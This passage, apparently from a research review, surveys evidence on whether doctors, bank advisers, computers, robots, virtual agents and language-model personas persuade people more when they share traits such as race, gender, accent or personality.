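None of the differences at the photograph stage was statistically significant. An offer of 10 dollars raised the share of men choosing the flu vaccine by 30 percentage points, so the men were paying attention to the tablet. After the meeting, men with a Black doctor accepted every service more often. The gap was largest for the cholesterol test, which required a finger prick.

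With only 14 doctors, a few unusually persuasive individuals could produce a large difference. Alsan and colleagues therefore recalculated the difference for all 3,003 ways of labelling six of the 14 doctors as Black. A difference as large as the observed one appeared in about 2% of these labellings for cholesterol and 4% for diabetes, but in more than 20% for blood pressure and body mass index, so the evidence is much stronger for the tests that need blood. When the researchers dropped the most persuasive Black doctor and the least persuasive non-Black doctor, a gap of about 11 points remained for the services that involved blood or an injection.

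Almost all the patients in the experiment were Black, so it resembles the made-up study that recruited only men. The Black doctors might have been better at persuading patients of any race. Alsan and colleagues looked for signs of this and found few. The two groups of doctors had similar experience and did about equally well on medical exam questions, and the non-Black doctors were more likely to say that their regular patients followed their advice. Twelve patients who weren't Black accepted fewer of the invasive services from Black doctors, but that sample is too small to support a conclusion.

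The men rated both groups of doctors equally highly, at about 4.8 out of 5, and 99% would recommend their doctor, so satisfaction ratings alone would have shown no effect of matching. The researchers think the Black doctors communicated better with these patients. Men with a Black doctor were about 10 percentage points more likely to raise other health issues, though this estimate is imprecise. One patient wrote that his Black doctor had talked him out of conspiracy theories about the flu vaccine.

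Men did not accept noticeably more tests when their doctor was close to them in age or had a similar level of education, although the researchers had not randomised those traits. On medical care more broadly, Alsan and colleagues cite a review of 30 observational studies that found the evidence on racial matching inconclusive, as well as more recent hospital studies in which patients who shared their doctor's race or gender were less likely to die. Survival depends on treatment as well as persuasion, so the hospital results don't show that patients followed advice more closely when the doctor resembled them.

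### Bank clients and their advisers

Bank records show whether clients act on advice after a meeting. *Birds of a Feather* (Stolper and Walter, 2019) covers 2,378 meetings between 1,431 clients of a German savings bank and 167 advisers. It compares each adviser's recommendations with what the client then bought or sold. The bank assigned clients to advisers more or less at random within three levels of service, and the advisers earned no commission.

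Clients followed the advice about 73% of the time. The demographic traits compared were gender, age, marital status and having children at home. Clients who shared the most traits with their adviser were 8.8 percentage points more likely to follow the advice than those who shared the fewest, after adjustment for other influences. This difference between the two extremes is about 0.20 SD. Spread evenly over the four traits, it would be about 0.05 SD each, and the canvassing experiments could not have ruled out an effect of that size for race.

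The effect came from different traits for men and women. Men were 3.9 points more likely to follow an adviser of their own gender, while for women the difference was −1.1 points and not significant. The HIV-prevention result was the reverse: gender similarity was associated with more change among women and made almost no difference among men. The men's result also counts against a simple version of the social-power account. Much of it may instead reflect a general advantage of male advisers. Averaged across male and female clients, male advisers had a 2.5-point advantage, and gender matching added 1.4 points.

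Among women, the effect came from sharing the adviser's marital status (6.3 points) or parental status (1.8 points). Only 10% of clients and 34% of advisers had a child at home, so in most pairs that shared parental status, neither person had one. It's hard to see why that would lead a client to buy a recommended fund.

Stolper and Walter found that similarity had no effect among clients who worked in finance and a weaker effect among long-standing customers. They conclude that similarity matters when clients know much less than the adviser. This fits the finding by Kumkale and colleagues that credible sources persuade most when people have no opinion and little knowledge. But fewer than 3% of the clients, about 39 people, worked in finance, so finding no effect among them is weak evidence.

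Advisers may also treat clients who share their traits differently from other clients. *Gender differences in financial advice*, which draws on about 27,000 meetings, reports that advisers recommended more expensive products to women and gave them fee rebates less often. Women with more financial aptitude rejected the recommendations more often, and the evidence of stereotyping was stronger for male advisers. If a woman at such a bank followed a female adviser more readily, she might be responding to a better offer rather than to the adviser's gender. The bank Stolper and Walter studied limited this problem by using standard sample portfolios, though its advisers could still explain them more patiently to some clients than to others.

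### When people only believe they match

A chatbot's designer can label it male or female but can't give it the experience of living as a man or a woman. Combs, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Perceived gender and political persuasion*, tested the effect of such a label. Just before the March 2020 Democratic primaries, they paired Democrats to discuss by text chat which candidate could best beat Donald Trump. Each person saw a male or female silhouette representing their partner, and in some mixed pairs the silhouette showed the wrong gender. All the partners were people, whereas other researchers have used automated accounts on social media.

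The researchers measured influence by asking people how much their partner had affected their views, and by checking whether they came to rate or rank the partner's favourite candidate higher. Men had more influence than women when the silhouettes showed their true genders, but women had more when the silhouettes showed the wrong ones. This happened even though the men then appeared to share their female partners' gender, which should have increased their influence. Women who appeared as men to their male partners gained no influence either.

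Both women and men contributed to the reversal. Women were not significantly influenced by a man they took for a woman, although they were influenced in every other condition. The mislabelled men became easier to persuade, even though they didn't know about the false label and saw their partner's gender correctly. Combs and colleagues think the women wrote differently to someone they believed was a woman, and the men responded to that. The gap therefore doesn't purely measure how people react to a similar source.

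Combs and colleagues also suggest that a label works badly when it clashes with the way someone writes. Men in the study used more words that people associate with men, whichever silhouette their partner saw. A language model could have the same problem if it doesn't sound like its persona, as happened in the study by Finch and colleagues. However, all 596 people who completed the chat study were Democrats, and uneven dropout may have made the groups less comparable.

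### Why the canvassing and medical results differ

Matching had a much larger effect in medicine than in canvassing, even when both effects are measured in standard deviations (SD). When 36% of people accept a cholesterol test, the SD of that yes-or-no choice is about 0.48, so the 26-point difference in Oakland is about 0.5 SD. In the canvassing experiments, the estimated benefit of shared race was no more than about 0.06 SD.

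Canvassing researchers measured attitudes, whereas Alsan and colleagues and Stolper and Walter measured what people did. Someone may already believe that a test is worthwhile but put it off until a person she trusts encourages her. The HIV-prevention results fit this idea, because similarity went with changes in behaviour and norms but not in attitudes. But studies that look beyond attitudes don't always find an effect, as Project RESPECT found no link between matching and infections. The Oakland doctors also carried out the tests they recommended, so the experiment can't show whether men found a Black doctor's advice more convincing or were just more willing to let him prick their fingers.

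Distrust rooted in experience better explains the size of the Oakland effect. Many Black Americans have reason to be wary of doctors. The US government's syphilis study in Tuskegee, Alabama, for example, left Black men untreated for decades. One man at the clinic refused the flu vaccine because he feared being experimented on. Among the 50 men who said they did not trust doctors at all to make decisions for them, the benefit of having a Black doctor was about 14 points larger than among those who trusted doctors completely. The standard error was 6.6 points, so the size of this difference is uncertain. Talking to a canvasser requires less trust, since a voter can listen for ten minutes, disagree and close the door.

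The shared trait may also have been more relevant in the clinic. A patient might expect a doctor of his own race to understand why he is afraid of a vaccine, but a canvasser's race is little evidence of whether she is right about transgender rights. Alsan and colleagues surveyed 1,490 other men. Nearly 65% of Black men and 70% of white men picked a doctor of their own race as the one who would best understand their concerns, but only about half picked one as the most qualified. Broockman and colleagues acknowledge that their topics often had nothing to do with the matched trait. Only one of the six canvassing experiments was about abortion, where gender presumably matters.

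Selection explains less of the disagreement. Matching would look more effective than it is if persuadable people opened the door more often to canvassers like themselves, but Broockman and colleagues found no sign of this where they had records. In Oakland, the men who came to the clinic were poorer, in worse health and less likely to have a regular doctor than those who stayed away. The researchers assigned doctors only after the men arrived, so this can't explain the difference in results between the two groups of doctors. It does mean the effect might be smaller among men who already see a doctor regularly.

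The most important difference may be that campaigns train canvassers to hold much the same conversation with everyone, while the Oakland doctors had no script. The doctors' notes suggest that their conversations went differently. When non-Black doctors' notes mentioned a patient's regular doctor, 60% of the mentions recorded an excuse for declining a service, such as a plan to get the vaccine elsewhere. For Black doctors, the figure was 14%. Perhaps patients made fewer excuses to Black doctors, or Black doctors were better at answering them. Only the first would be an effect of resemblance on the patient. To separate the two, researchers would need doctors of both races to say the same words, but this would also remove the natural conversation that may have made the difference.

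### What a machine could reproduce

The photograph is the easiest part of the Oakland experiment for a chatbot to copy, but seeing it did not by itself change what the men chose. They had not yet heard any advice, so a matched face might still matter while the chatbot is speaking. But a designer can't assume that a matched face would produce the 26-point difference in cholesterol testing.

Good conversation is more promising to copy. If the Black doctors succeeded because they drew out patients' worries and answered them without condescension, software could try to do the same without claiming a race. Stolper and Walter, writing about the digital wealth management of the 2010s, thought that automated investment advice could not easily reproduce the mutual understanding between similar people. A language model can now discuss a client's worries at length, but it still can't offer the experience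 of having faced the same choices.

A Black man who fears that doctors will experiment on him might find an AI adviser less threatening, or he might see it as another experiment. Giving the adviser a Black face might not be enough to reassure him, since the Black doctors in Oakland also had licences and reputations to lose.

A human messenger's effect on perceived norms may be the hardest for a chatbot to reproduce. When a woman runs an HIV-prevention session for other women, her own views are some evidence of what women like them think about condoms. A chatbot has no sexual partners or neighbours, so it can only tell the user what other women do. Durantini and colleagues report that programmes that told participants that friends and partners supported condom use failed with everyone except teenagers.

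## Experiments with computers, virtual agents and robots before language models

The claim that people respond to a machine similar to themselves as they would to a similar person comes mostly from Nass, Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University. The group usually took a finding about how people treat one another, replaced one of the people with a computer and repeated the experiment to see whether the finding still held (Johnson and Gardner, 2005, *Effects of Team-Based Computer Interaction*). They used this procedure to test the computers-as-social-actors account on politeness, flattery, teamwork, gender stereotypes and similarity.

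An experiment of this kind can show that people apply a social rule to computers, but testing whether they apply it as strongly as they do to humans also requires participants who deal with a human.

### Matched personalities

The first test of similarity concerned personality. Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995), in *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, used a questionnaire to classify 48 people as dominant or submissive, then had each work on a problem with a computer. The "dominant" computer displayed assertions and commands, reported high confidence in them and always went first. The "submissive" computer displayed questions and suggestions, reported low confidence in them and went second. Both computers gave the same information.

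People matched with a computer of their own type rated it friendlier and more competent, and were more satisfied with the interaction. The published test statistics correspond to differences of about 0.6 SD for friendliness and 1.0 SD for competence. The larger effect on competence is surprising, because liking a human communicator doesn't seem to affect how competent people think they are. But each combination of person and computer had only 12 people, so neither figure is precise. Nass and colleagues reported only ratings, so the result doesn't show whether anyone followed the computer's suggestions.

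Nass and Kwan Min Lee extended the finding to synthetic speech in 2001. In their first experiment, 72 people heard book reviews read by a voice that sounded extroverted (loud, fast and varied in pitch) or introverted. Participants preferred the voice that matched their personality, and when the voice matched, they also had a higher opinion of the reviews and the reviewer. A second experiment, based on an online auction site, gave the same result.

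Other researchers soon found the opposite, including some from the same group. Katherine Isbister and Nass reported in 2000 that people tended to prefer an on-screen character whose personality complemented their own. Kwan Min Lee, Peng and colleagues then tested AIBO, Sony's robot dog, and found that people enjoyed the robot more, and rated it as more intelligent and more socially attractive, when its personality differed from theirs.

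In 2021, Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues pooled 13 studies of robots, with 980 participants in total, in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*. Matching a robot's personality to the user's correlated with acceptance at 0.24, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.43. Results varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The researchers also defined acceptance broadly, including outcomes such as enjoyment, trust and preference for one robot over another. Two of the outcomes were only whether people perceived the robot's personality as similar to their own, which is a check that the matching worked. Esterwood and colleagues note that none of the studies measured social influence or actual use.

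The average may also hide opposite preferences. Craenen, Deshmukh and colleagues had 30 people rate 45 robot gestures. Fifteen people rated a robot higher the more its personality seemed to resemble their own, nine rated it lower, and the other six showed no significant relation. Matching a robot's personality to every user's would therefore put some users off, and its designer might have no way of knowing which. *Should I be introvert or extrovert*, a 2022 experiment with 46 people, found that similarity made robots more attractive, but that no demographic variable predicted who would show the effect.

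Later work partly upheld the early findings on matched personality, but only for how much people like a machine. That support concerns the machine's manner, such as its use of commands, rather than demographic traits such as age or race.

### Computers as teammates

In a stricter test, Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996, *Can computers be teammates?*) examined whether people can share a group with a machine. They gave 56 students the Desert Survival Problem, which involves ranking 12 items by their usefulness to someone stranded in a desert. Each student then exchanged views on the items with a computer and ranked them again. The computer's ranking was the student's own with each item moved by a set amount, so the two rankings differed equally for every student.

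The researchers told half of the students that they were on the "blue team" with a "blue computer", and the other half that each of them was a "blue individual" working with a "green computer". Separately, they told half of the students that they would receive the same evaluation as the computer, and the rest that only their own work would count.

Nass and colleagues found that the shared label had no detectable effect on any outcome they measured, but the shared evaluation affected all of them. Students who shared an evaluation with the computer felt more similar to it, thought its information was better and friendlier, and moved their final rankings closer to its ranking. The shift in rankings was about 0.9 SD, and it is one of the few results in this early work that shows influence rather than approval.

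Later writers have sometimes misreported this result. *Self-Guided Web-Based Interventions*, a review of virtual agents in online health programmes, describes people cooperating more with a computer because they shared a team colour, but the shared colour was the part of the experiment that failed. That part is the more relevant one for demographic matching, because giving a chatbot the user's gender or race is more like giving it a label than giving it a stake in the outcome. The blue label's failure suggests that people don't form groups with machines in the way Tajfel's schoolboys formed groups with one another.

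However, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect of the label. Nass and colleagues argued that low statistical power was unlikely to explain the null result, partly because the test statistics for the label were so low. But the comparison had only 28 people on each side, so a true effect on conformity of about half a standard deviation remains possible. Nass and colleagues also suggested that a label might work only when it makes people feel that they depend on each other.

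The effect of shared evaluation also has more than one explanation. A student whose evaluation depends on the computer has a practical reason to take its ranking seriously, whether or not it feels like a teammate. Students' reports of greater similarity may also have been partly accurate, because two of the six questions about similarity asked how closely the student's final ranking resembled the computer's, and students who had conformed more did have more similar rankings. No one in the experiment worked with a human teammate, so the claim that computer teams have the same effects as human ones rests on comparison with other studies.

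Johnson and Gardner tried again with 60 students in Australia, who worked alone, belonged to a team of people, or belonged to a team that included the computers. Across the whole sample, the type of team had no significant effect. They had predicted a stronger effect among people with more computer experience, so they analysed those 28 students separately. Experienced students who had the computer on their team rated its information lower than those in the all-human team did (4.6 against 5.8) and said they were less open to its influence (4.5 against 6.0).

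Johnson and Gardner report that these students' final answers were also further from the computer's. This result is harder to assess because they describe the score in one place as the amount that answers changed and in another as the distance from the computer's answers, so a high score could mean opposite things. They explain the rejection as a "black sheep" effect, in which people judge a disappointing member of their own group more harshly than an outsider. On this view, the students rejected the computer because they had accepted it as a member of their group. But if both following a computer and ignoring it count as treating it like a person, the explanation is very hard to test.

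A later online study, summarised in *Emerging Scholars' Showcase*, had even less success creating a team with words alone. It described an AI system to 217 people as either a teammate or a tool, and the description did not change how they saw its role. None of this work supports the idea that a shared label gives a machine influence. The evidence for an effect of shared stakes is more promising, but it comes from a single small experiment.

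### The politeness experiment, thirty years later

Researchers have rarely repeated the Stanford experiments exactly, but Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, did so for the 1994 study of politeness that helped launch the account. In the 1994 study, a computer taught students some facts, tested them and praised its own teaching. The students then rated it, either on the same computer or on an identical one in the next room. People tend to judge someone's work more kindly when that person asks for their opinion, and the students did the same for the computer. They rated it 5.6 when answering on the same computer and 4.5 when answering on the other one, a difference of about 1.5 SD.

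The original politeness result came from ten people per condition. Heyselaar tested 132 people in the Netherlands and found an average of 5.7 in both conditions (d = −0.03). With that sample size, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 0.3 SD, so a small politeness effect is still possible, but not one as large as the original.

Heyselaar concludes that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. A computer that taught and praised was new in the early 1990s but isn't now. The replication can't confirm this explanation, because it didn't test a newer technology for comparison. A simpler possibility is that the effect was always small or absent and the tiny groups made it look larger, as probably happened in early experiments on human persuaders who resembled their audience.

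Heyselaar also mentions that people today may assume all computers are connected, in which case students might have been polite on both machines. Consistent with this, the average in both conditions was slightly above the original same-computer score. The replication does not bear directly on similarity, because people can be polite to a computer without feeling similar to it. Heyselaar calls for direct replications of the other experiments too.

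*Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) argues that the account should still apply to chatbots because they are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty produces the response, however, a matched chatbot should lose its advantage as people get used to chatbots.

Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020) had already proposed a different revision in *Building a Stronger CASA*. As *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* explains it, people who spend enough time with machines develop separate habits for dealing with them, and use those instead of the habits they learned with people. That would explain why people might be polite to one device and not to another. But it also removes the original reason to expect similarity to make a machine more persuasive, since users could learn that a chatbot's gender or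 accent has no bearing on what it knows.

Evidence from outside the replication points to a weaker version of the account, in which people respond to social cues from machines, but less than they respond to people and perhaps less than they used to. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) described the same interviewer to people as either a human or a computer, and people made more effort to please or engage the "human". *Evolving chatbots, shifted perceptions*, a Tilburg University near-replication of a 2019 study, found that a conversational style still made a chatbot seem more socially present, though the effects were generally smaller than in the original.

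### Men, women and gendered machines

Researchers have matched machines to users by gender more often than by any other demographic trait. Eun-Ju Lee, Nass and Scott Brave tested gender matching in 2000 with obviously synthetic voices. Participants faced a series of dilemmas while a male or female computer voice argued for one of the options. The male voice had more influence overall, and participants also conformed more to the voice of their own gender. The experiment measured people's choices as well as their ratings.

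Rosanna Guadagno and colleagues found a similar result in 2007 with virtual people. Participants in virtual reality listened to a speech about campus security, and their attitudes changed more when the speaker shared their gender.

Catherine Zanbaka and colleagues had found the reverse a year earlier. Their participants heard a persuasive passage from a male or female speaker, who was a real person, a virtual human or a non-human virtual character. With all three kinds of speaker, men changed their attitudes more after hearing a female speaker, and women after hearing a male one. The virtual speakers were as persuasive as the real people, which supports the claim that people treat virtual speakers like human ones. But the results contradict the claim that similarity makes either more persuasive.

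Robots have also had more success with people of the opposite gender. In a 2009 experiment by Mikey Siegel, Cynthia Breazeal and Michael Norton, a humanoid robot with a male or female voice asked visitors to the Museum of Science in Boston for a donation. Men were more likely to give money to the female robot, while women showed little preference. Visitors also tended to rate the robot of the opposite sex as more credible and trustworthy. The donations are stronger evidence of influence than questionnaire answers because they are behaviour, but giving money to a robot differs from believing its advice.

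Lim, Schmälzle and Bente (2024), in *Artificial social influence via human-embodied AI agent interaction in immersive virtual reality*, studied the same question with virtual health coaches that used the language model GPT-4, so people could talk to them freely. As in the older experiments, the researchers matched gender through the coach's body, voice and name. After two conversations of about five minutes each, participants chose a snack that they believed was a thank-you gift. The researchers counted nuts and fruit snacks as healthy, and cookies and sugary crackers as unhealthy.

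The published coefficients make it possible to work out how many of the 37 people in the gender analysis chose a healthy snack.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Male coach | 4 of 9 | 9 of 12 |
| Female coach | 5 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

In total, 9 of the 19 people with a coach of their own gender chose a healthy snack, compared with 14 of the 18 with a coach of the opposite gender. A few different choices would have removed this gap of 30 percentage points. Lim and colleagues report two tests of the interaction, one just below the usual significance threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.048) and one just above it (p = 0.064), and conclude that the difference was not significant. They also didn't know which snacks people would have chosen without a coach.

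Eye-tracking gave a clearer result, though mainly for men, who looked at the female coach for a larger share of the conversation than at the male one. Women looked somewhat longer at the male coach, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Lim and colleagues suggest that attraction may partly explain the pattern, since both coaches were good-looking. Such attention doesn't necessarily make the advice more persuasive, because someone looking at a coach's face may not be thinking about nutrition.

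The experiment also shows how a shared trait can fail to lead to influence. Matching made people, especially men, feel that the coach looked more like them, but it did not make them like the coach more or feel that the coach thought like them.

Other experiments that Lim and colleagues review found that matching gender helped, but mostly on outcomes other than persuasion. People trusted a virtual sales representative of their own gender more and were more willing to buy, and they felt less resistance to a robot adviser that shared their gender. Female students became more interested in an engineering career after meeting a female virtual role model. That comparison included only female students, so the female role model may have been more effective regardless of the student's gender.

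The contradiction might come from the topics or the particular speakers, but not from the type of outcome, since Guadagno and Zanbaka both measured attitudes after a speech. Each experiment used only a few faces and voices, and if men were drawn to one attractive female character, that would produce a cross-gender effect that another character might not. Chance is at least as good an explanation. When Broockman and colleagues pooled conversations between thousands of voters and human canvassers, sharing a gender made almost no difference. If the true effect for virtual speakers is also close to zero, small experiments will sometimes find a same-gender effect and sometimes a cross-gender one, and researchers will publish both because both are interesting. Later work has therefore not upheld the 2000 result on gendered voices.

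### Race and accent

The Stanford group also tested ethnicity. In an experiment that Nass, Isbister and Eun-Ju Lee described in 2000, Korean and White American participants discussed dilemmas with a partner who had a Korean or a White face. Participants rated an agent of their own ethnicity as more attractive, trustworthy, persuasive and intelligent. The effects were similar when participants believed the partner was a person on a video link. The experiment paired participants of each ethnicity with partners of both, so a general preference for one face can't explain the result. However, ratings of persuasiveness are weaker evidence of persuasion than they seem, because Eder and colleagues found that the people who rate a model as most persuasive can be those who already agree with it.

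Users have since rated race-matched agents favourably, particularly African American users. *Creating an African American-Sounding TTS* (Pinhanez, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a 2020 study of therapy chatbots by Liao and He. Users felt closer to a chatbot of their own racial identity and were more satisfied with it, and they felt less comfortable disclosing things to one of a different identity. African American participants had the strongest preference for a match. These outcomes don't show that users acted on the chatbot's advice. Willingness to disclose may matter more in therapy than in comparing insurance policies, though, because a therapist can do little for someone who won't talk.

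People also choose similar agents when they can. In *Exploring the Effects of User-Agent and User-Designer Similarity in Virtual Human Design*, Feijóo-García, Wrenn and colleagues (2024) asked 481 computer science students to design a virtual human that would talk about mental health with students like them. Most designed one that resembled themselves, which is less surprising given that instruction. According to *Embodiment and interaction guidelines for designing credible, trustworthy embodied conversational agents*, users generally preferred a youthful character of their own ethnicity but had no significant preference about its gender.

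With virtual tutors, researchers can test what students learn as well as which tutor they prefer. Baylor and Kim (2003), in *The Role of Gender and Ethnicity in Pedagogical Agent Perception*, randomly assigned 139 students to a male or female tutor who was African American or White. Students' ratings of African American and White tutors depended partly on their own ethnicity. Overall, students also found the male tutors more agreeable and were more satisfied after working with them.

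Feijóo-García and colleagues describe several other experiments in which students preferred tutors of their own ethnicity. They also report that students applied what they had learned to new problems better after working with Black tutors than with White ones. That is an effect of the tutor's race, and it doesn't show that students learned more from tutors who shared their own race.

In 2007, Nils Dahlbäck, Nass and two colleagues had 96 American and Swedish participants listen to tourist information in English about an American or a Swedish city, read in an American or a Swedish accent. Participants rated the speaker with their own accent as more knowledgeable, even when the city was in the other speaker's country. Similarity therefore affected ratings more than a cue to expertise did, the reverse of what Woodside and Davenport had found when salesmen sold tape-player cleaners. However,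 the salesmen's customers had to spend their own money, while Dahlbäck's participants only had to fill in a questionnaire.

Pinhanez and colleagues also cite a study of healthcare robots by Tamagawa and colleagues. New Zealanders heard New Zealand, British and American accents, and thought better of a robot with an accent like their own. Because all the listeners were New Zealanders, we can't tell whether they liked the accent because they shared it or because people in general find it appealing.

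A synthetic voice can match a listener's demographic traits only if the listener recognises those traits in it. Pinhanez and colleagues built a synthetic voice from recordings of a professional African American speaker. In two studies, American listeners overwhelmingly identified a comparable White synthetic voice as White but could not correctly identify the race of the African American voice. A group of African American professionals recognised it easily. They suspected that other listeners expected an African American speaker to use slang or make grammatical errors. So a matched voice could influence the listeners it is meant for without others noticing the match. But exaggerating the accent until every listener recognised it might offend the intended listeners, as a chatbot that used dialect did in a study by Basoah and colleagues.

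A demographic cue can also fail because it conflicts with another cue. Nass and Brave paired White Australian and Korean faces with voices and text that either fit the face or didn't, and people trusted the agent less when they didn't fit. A chatbot whose face matches the user's demographic traits but whose voice doesn't might therefore persuade less than one that matches in neither.

Later ratings have mostly supported the early finding on race and accent, with some exceptions. For example, a racial match made no detectable difference to trust in the AI interviewers tested by Lau and colleagues. Almost none of these studies tested whether people are more likely to follow a machine's advice when its race or accent matches their own.

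### Mimicked movements and blended faces

Software can also copy the individual user more exactly than a human adviser can, and copying head movements may be enough to make it more persuasive. In a 2005 virtual reality study by Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee, 69 students listened to an agent argue that students should have to carry identity cards on campus. For some students, the agent repeated their own head movements four seconds later. For the rest, it played back another participant's head movements. Students whose movements it mimicked agreed with the agent more and rated it more positively, and very few noticed the mimicry.

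The result suggests that a similarity can affect a user who doesn't notice it. But nodding like the user isn't a demographic similarity, since anyone can do it. Mimicry may work by making the conversation feel smooth or the agent seem attentive.

Joanna Hale and Antonia Hamilton tested mimicry more strictly in 2016. In their first experiment, 50 people talked to virtual characters that did or did not copy their head and upper-body movements. Participants felt somewhat more rapport with the characters that copied them. After registering their predictions in advance, the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 people of European or East Asian background, using characters of both appearances. This time mimicry did not affect rapport or trust, whether or not the character shared the participant's background. Neither experiment measured persuasion, so Bailenson and Yee's finding on agreement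 could still be correct, but the second result weakens the usual explanation for it.

In one study, people trusted a voice assistant more after it matched their conversational style. Metcalf, Theobald and colleagues (2019), in *Mirroring to Build Trust in Digital Assistants*, had an experimenter operate the assistant and match the length and chattiness of its replies to each user's requests. A chatty request about the weather might bring advice not to bother with a sweater, while a terse one brought only the temperature and "clear". Average trust among the 20 participants rose from 4.0 before the study to 4.46 afterwards on a 7-point scale. But the study had no control group and everyone used the mirroring assistant last, so trust may have risen simply because the assistant had answered their questions. In addition, 70% of participants preferred a chatty assistant, though only 60% were chatty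 themselves.

In three experiments published in 2008, Bailenson, Shanto Iyengar and colleagues created a closer resemblance by digitally blending photographs of American politicians with photographs of voters. Each voter saw one candidate blended with their own face and another blended with a stranger's. When the candidates were unfamiliar, voters preferred the one blended with their own face. They did not notice the blending.

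Facial similarity had less effect when voters had other information. A week before the 2004 presidential election, blending voters' faces into those of George W. Bush and John Kerry had no effect on strong supporters of either party, though it swayed weak partisans and independents. In a later comparison, party and policy had much larger effects than facial similarity, which still mattered only for less familiar candidates. This fits the finding by Kumkale and colleagues that credible sources have the most influence on people without an opinion. But the voters were choosing between candidates, which is different from deciding whether to accept a candidate's arguments.

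The technique has been less reliable with artificial agents. Van Vugt, Bailenson and colleagues (2008) had 64 students each work with two virtual agents, one of which looked somewhat like the student. The resemblance only "sometimes" affected the students' responses, and again they did not notice it.

Combining several kinds of resemblance may work better. In a 2015 experiment by Frank Verberne and colleagues, 111 people used a driving simulator with a virtual driver. For some, the driver had a face blended with their own, copied their head movements and shared their goals for the journey, such as comfort or speed. These participants trusted their driver more than others trusted a dissimilar one, both before and after the drive. But shared goals alone are a good reason to trust a driver, because it will drive more as the passenger wants. Since the three kinds of similarity always came together,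 the experiment can't show whether the face or the head movements added anything.

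## Experiments in which a language model takes on the user's traits

Language models should make matching easy to test, because researchers can change a model's persona and nothing else. A direct test would randomly assign a trait to a model, have the model advise users who do and don't share it, and record whether they change their minds or follow the advice. Researchers don't appear to have published a large test of this kind for gender, race or age. The snack experiment by Lim and colleagues is a direct test for gender, but its analysis of matching included only 37 people. Most other studies provide indirect evidence, because they measure trust rather than influence, or examine a shared opinion or party rather than a demographic trait.

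### Gender and age

The largest experiments on a machine's gender varied its voice. Preece's *Gender, Political Persuasion, and Generative AI* describes phone conversations in which AI agents tried to change 4,300 people's views on a political topic. All the agents had the same prompt, and each was randomly assigned a male or a female voice. The voice's gender made no overall difference to persuasion. However, agents with female voices were less persuasive when they took political positions that clashed with gender stereotypes, while agents with male voices were not.

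Male and female voices could be equally persuasive on average even if listeners were persuaded more by a voice of their own gender. If male voices moved men by 10 points and women by 6, and female voices did the opposite, both would average 8 across equal numbers of men and women. Preece's reported findings concern the voice and its position, not whether the listener shared the voice's gender, so they don't settle whether matching matters. They suggest, however, that giving every woman a female-voiced adviser could make the advice less persuasive on some topics.

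In *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran five field experiments with 123,946 automated calls to customers. How old the voice sounded had no overall effect, and its gender mattered only in combination with its emotional tone. The effects of voice also differed between male and female customers. A matching effect could explain this difference, but so could men and women preferring different tones. The effects also varied with the product's price, the type of city and the day of the week, so a general preference for similar voices is unlikely to account for the results.

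One advertising test does seem to favour matching. Grow Progress' *Case Study* compared male and female voices, both human and AI, reading a political advertisement about drug prices. The AI male voice had the largest effects among men, and the human female voice had the largest effects among women. But the women's result doesn't support matching an AI voice, because the AI female voice was clearly the least effective of the four overall. The company also used only one recording of each voice, so the differences could come from how well each recording turned out.

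The dental videos gave a different result. Women intended to follow the instructions more closely after watching the male avatar. To explain this, Benadof and colleagues compared women's ratings of the two avatars and found no sizeable difference in clarity, engagement, voice or appearance. This is some evidence against the possibility that women were responding to the male avatar's jacket. It also means that no one could have predicted from the ratings which avatar's instructions women would intend to follow more closely.

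There is even less evidence on age. Lau and colleagues cite an experiment in which students who identified strongly with their age group rated an older-sounding AI instructor as more credible. They suggest that people expect professors to be older and that this expectation can outweigh similarity.

Expertise may also outweigh similarity in health advice. *A randomized factorial experiment* tested a chatbot prototype that gave Black women information about breast cancer screening. Participants trusted the chatbot more when it had the persona of a doctor than when it had no persona. The persona of a peer did not increase trust significantly, though ratings were higher. The experiment had a 76% chance of detecting the effects its designers expected, so it may have missed a small benefit of the peer persona. Still, the result resembles the one from the music shop, where a salesman's expertise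 increased sales more than his similarity to the customer did.

### A matched interviewer with bad news

The mock job interviews come closest to a direct test of race, although Lau and colleagues did not measure persuasion. GPT-4o-mini generated the interviewer's replies, and all four avatars had the same voice. Matching did not detectably affect participants' trust ratings, which they gave before the avatar told them all that they had not got the job.

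After this rejection, however, participants agreed more that their ethnicity had influenced how the interviewer treated them when its race differed from theirs (2.19 against 1.82 on a 5-point scale). Both averages are on the disagreeing side, so most people did not suspect prejudice. But the result suggests that a mismatch could matter most when an adviser gives bad news. A user whose AI adviser tells her that she can't afford a house may wonder whether it would have told a white customer the same. Lau and colleagues didn't measure trust again after the rejection, so they can't show whether the suspicion reduced it.

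A partial match seemed to make the decision look less fair. On a 5-point scale, participants' ratings averaged 2.92 when the avatar shared both their race and gender, 2.90 when it shared neither, 2.64 when it shared only their gender, and 2.62 when it shared only their race. If this result holds up, a designer who can match only one trait might do better to match neither.

This result may be due to chance, though. Lau and colleagues reported 24 tests of matching, covering trust, perceived bias, fairness, the wording of participants' answers and where they looked. If matching had no effect, about one of these tests would still be significant by chance. Four were significant, with p-values between 0.027 and 0.038. The effect on perceived bias at least follows from theories of group membership, but those theories don't predict that a partial match would be worse than no match.

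### Why simulated users can't settle it

Some researchers have simulated persuasion by having one language model play the adviser and another play a user whose background either matches the adviser's or doesn't. This is inexpensive and lets researchers try thousands of combinations. But a model playing a 60-year-old Black woman has learned from human writing how people expect such a woman to respond, and those expectations can be wrong. Broockman and colleagues found that most specialists wrongly expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race, and a simulation could easily reproduce that error.

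Models also behave differently with real people. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) found that a model's advice in conversation differed from the attitudes it expressed when researchers questioned it alone, because it adapted to the user's perspective. Simulations can help researchers find problems in an experiment's instructions before people take part, but they provide no evidence that people would follow a matched adviser.

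### Dialect and stereotypes

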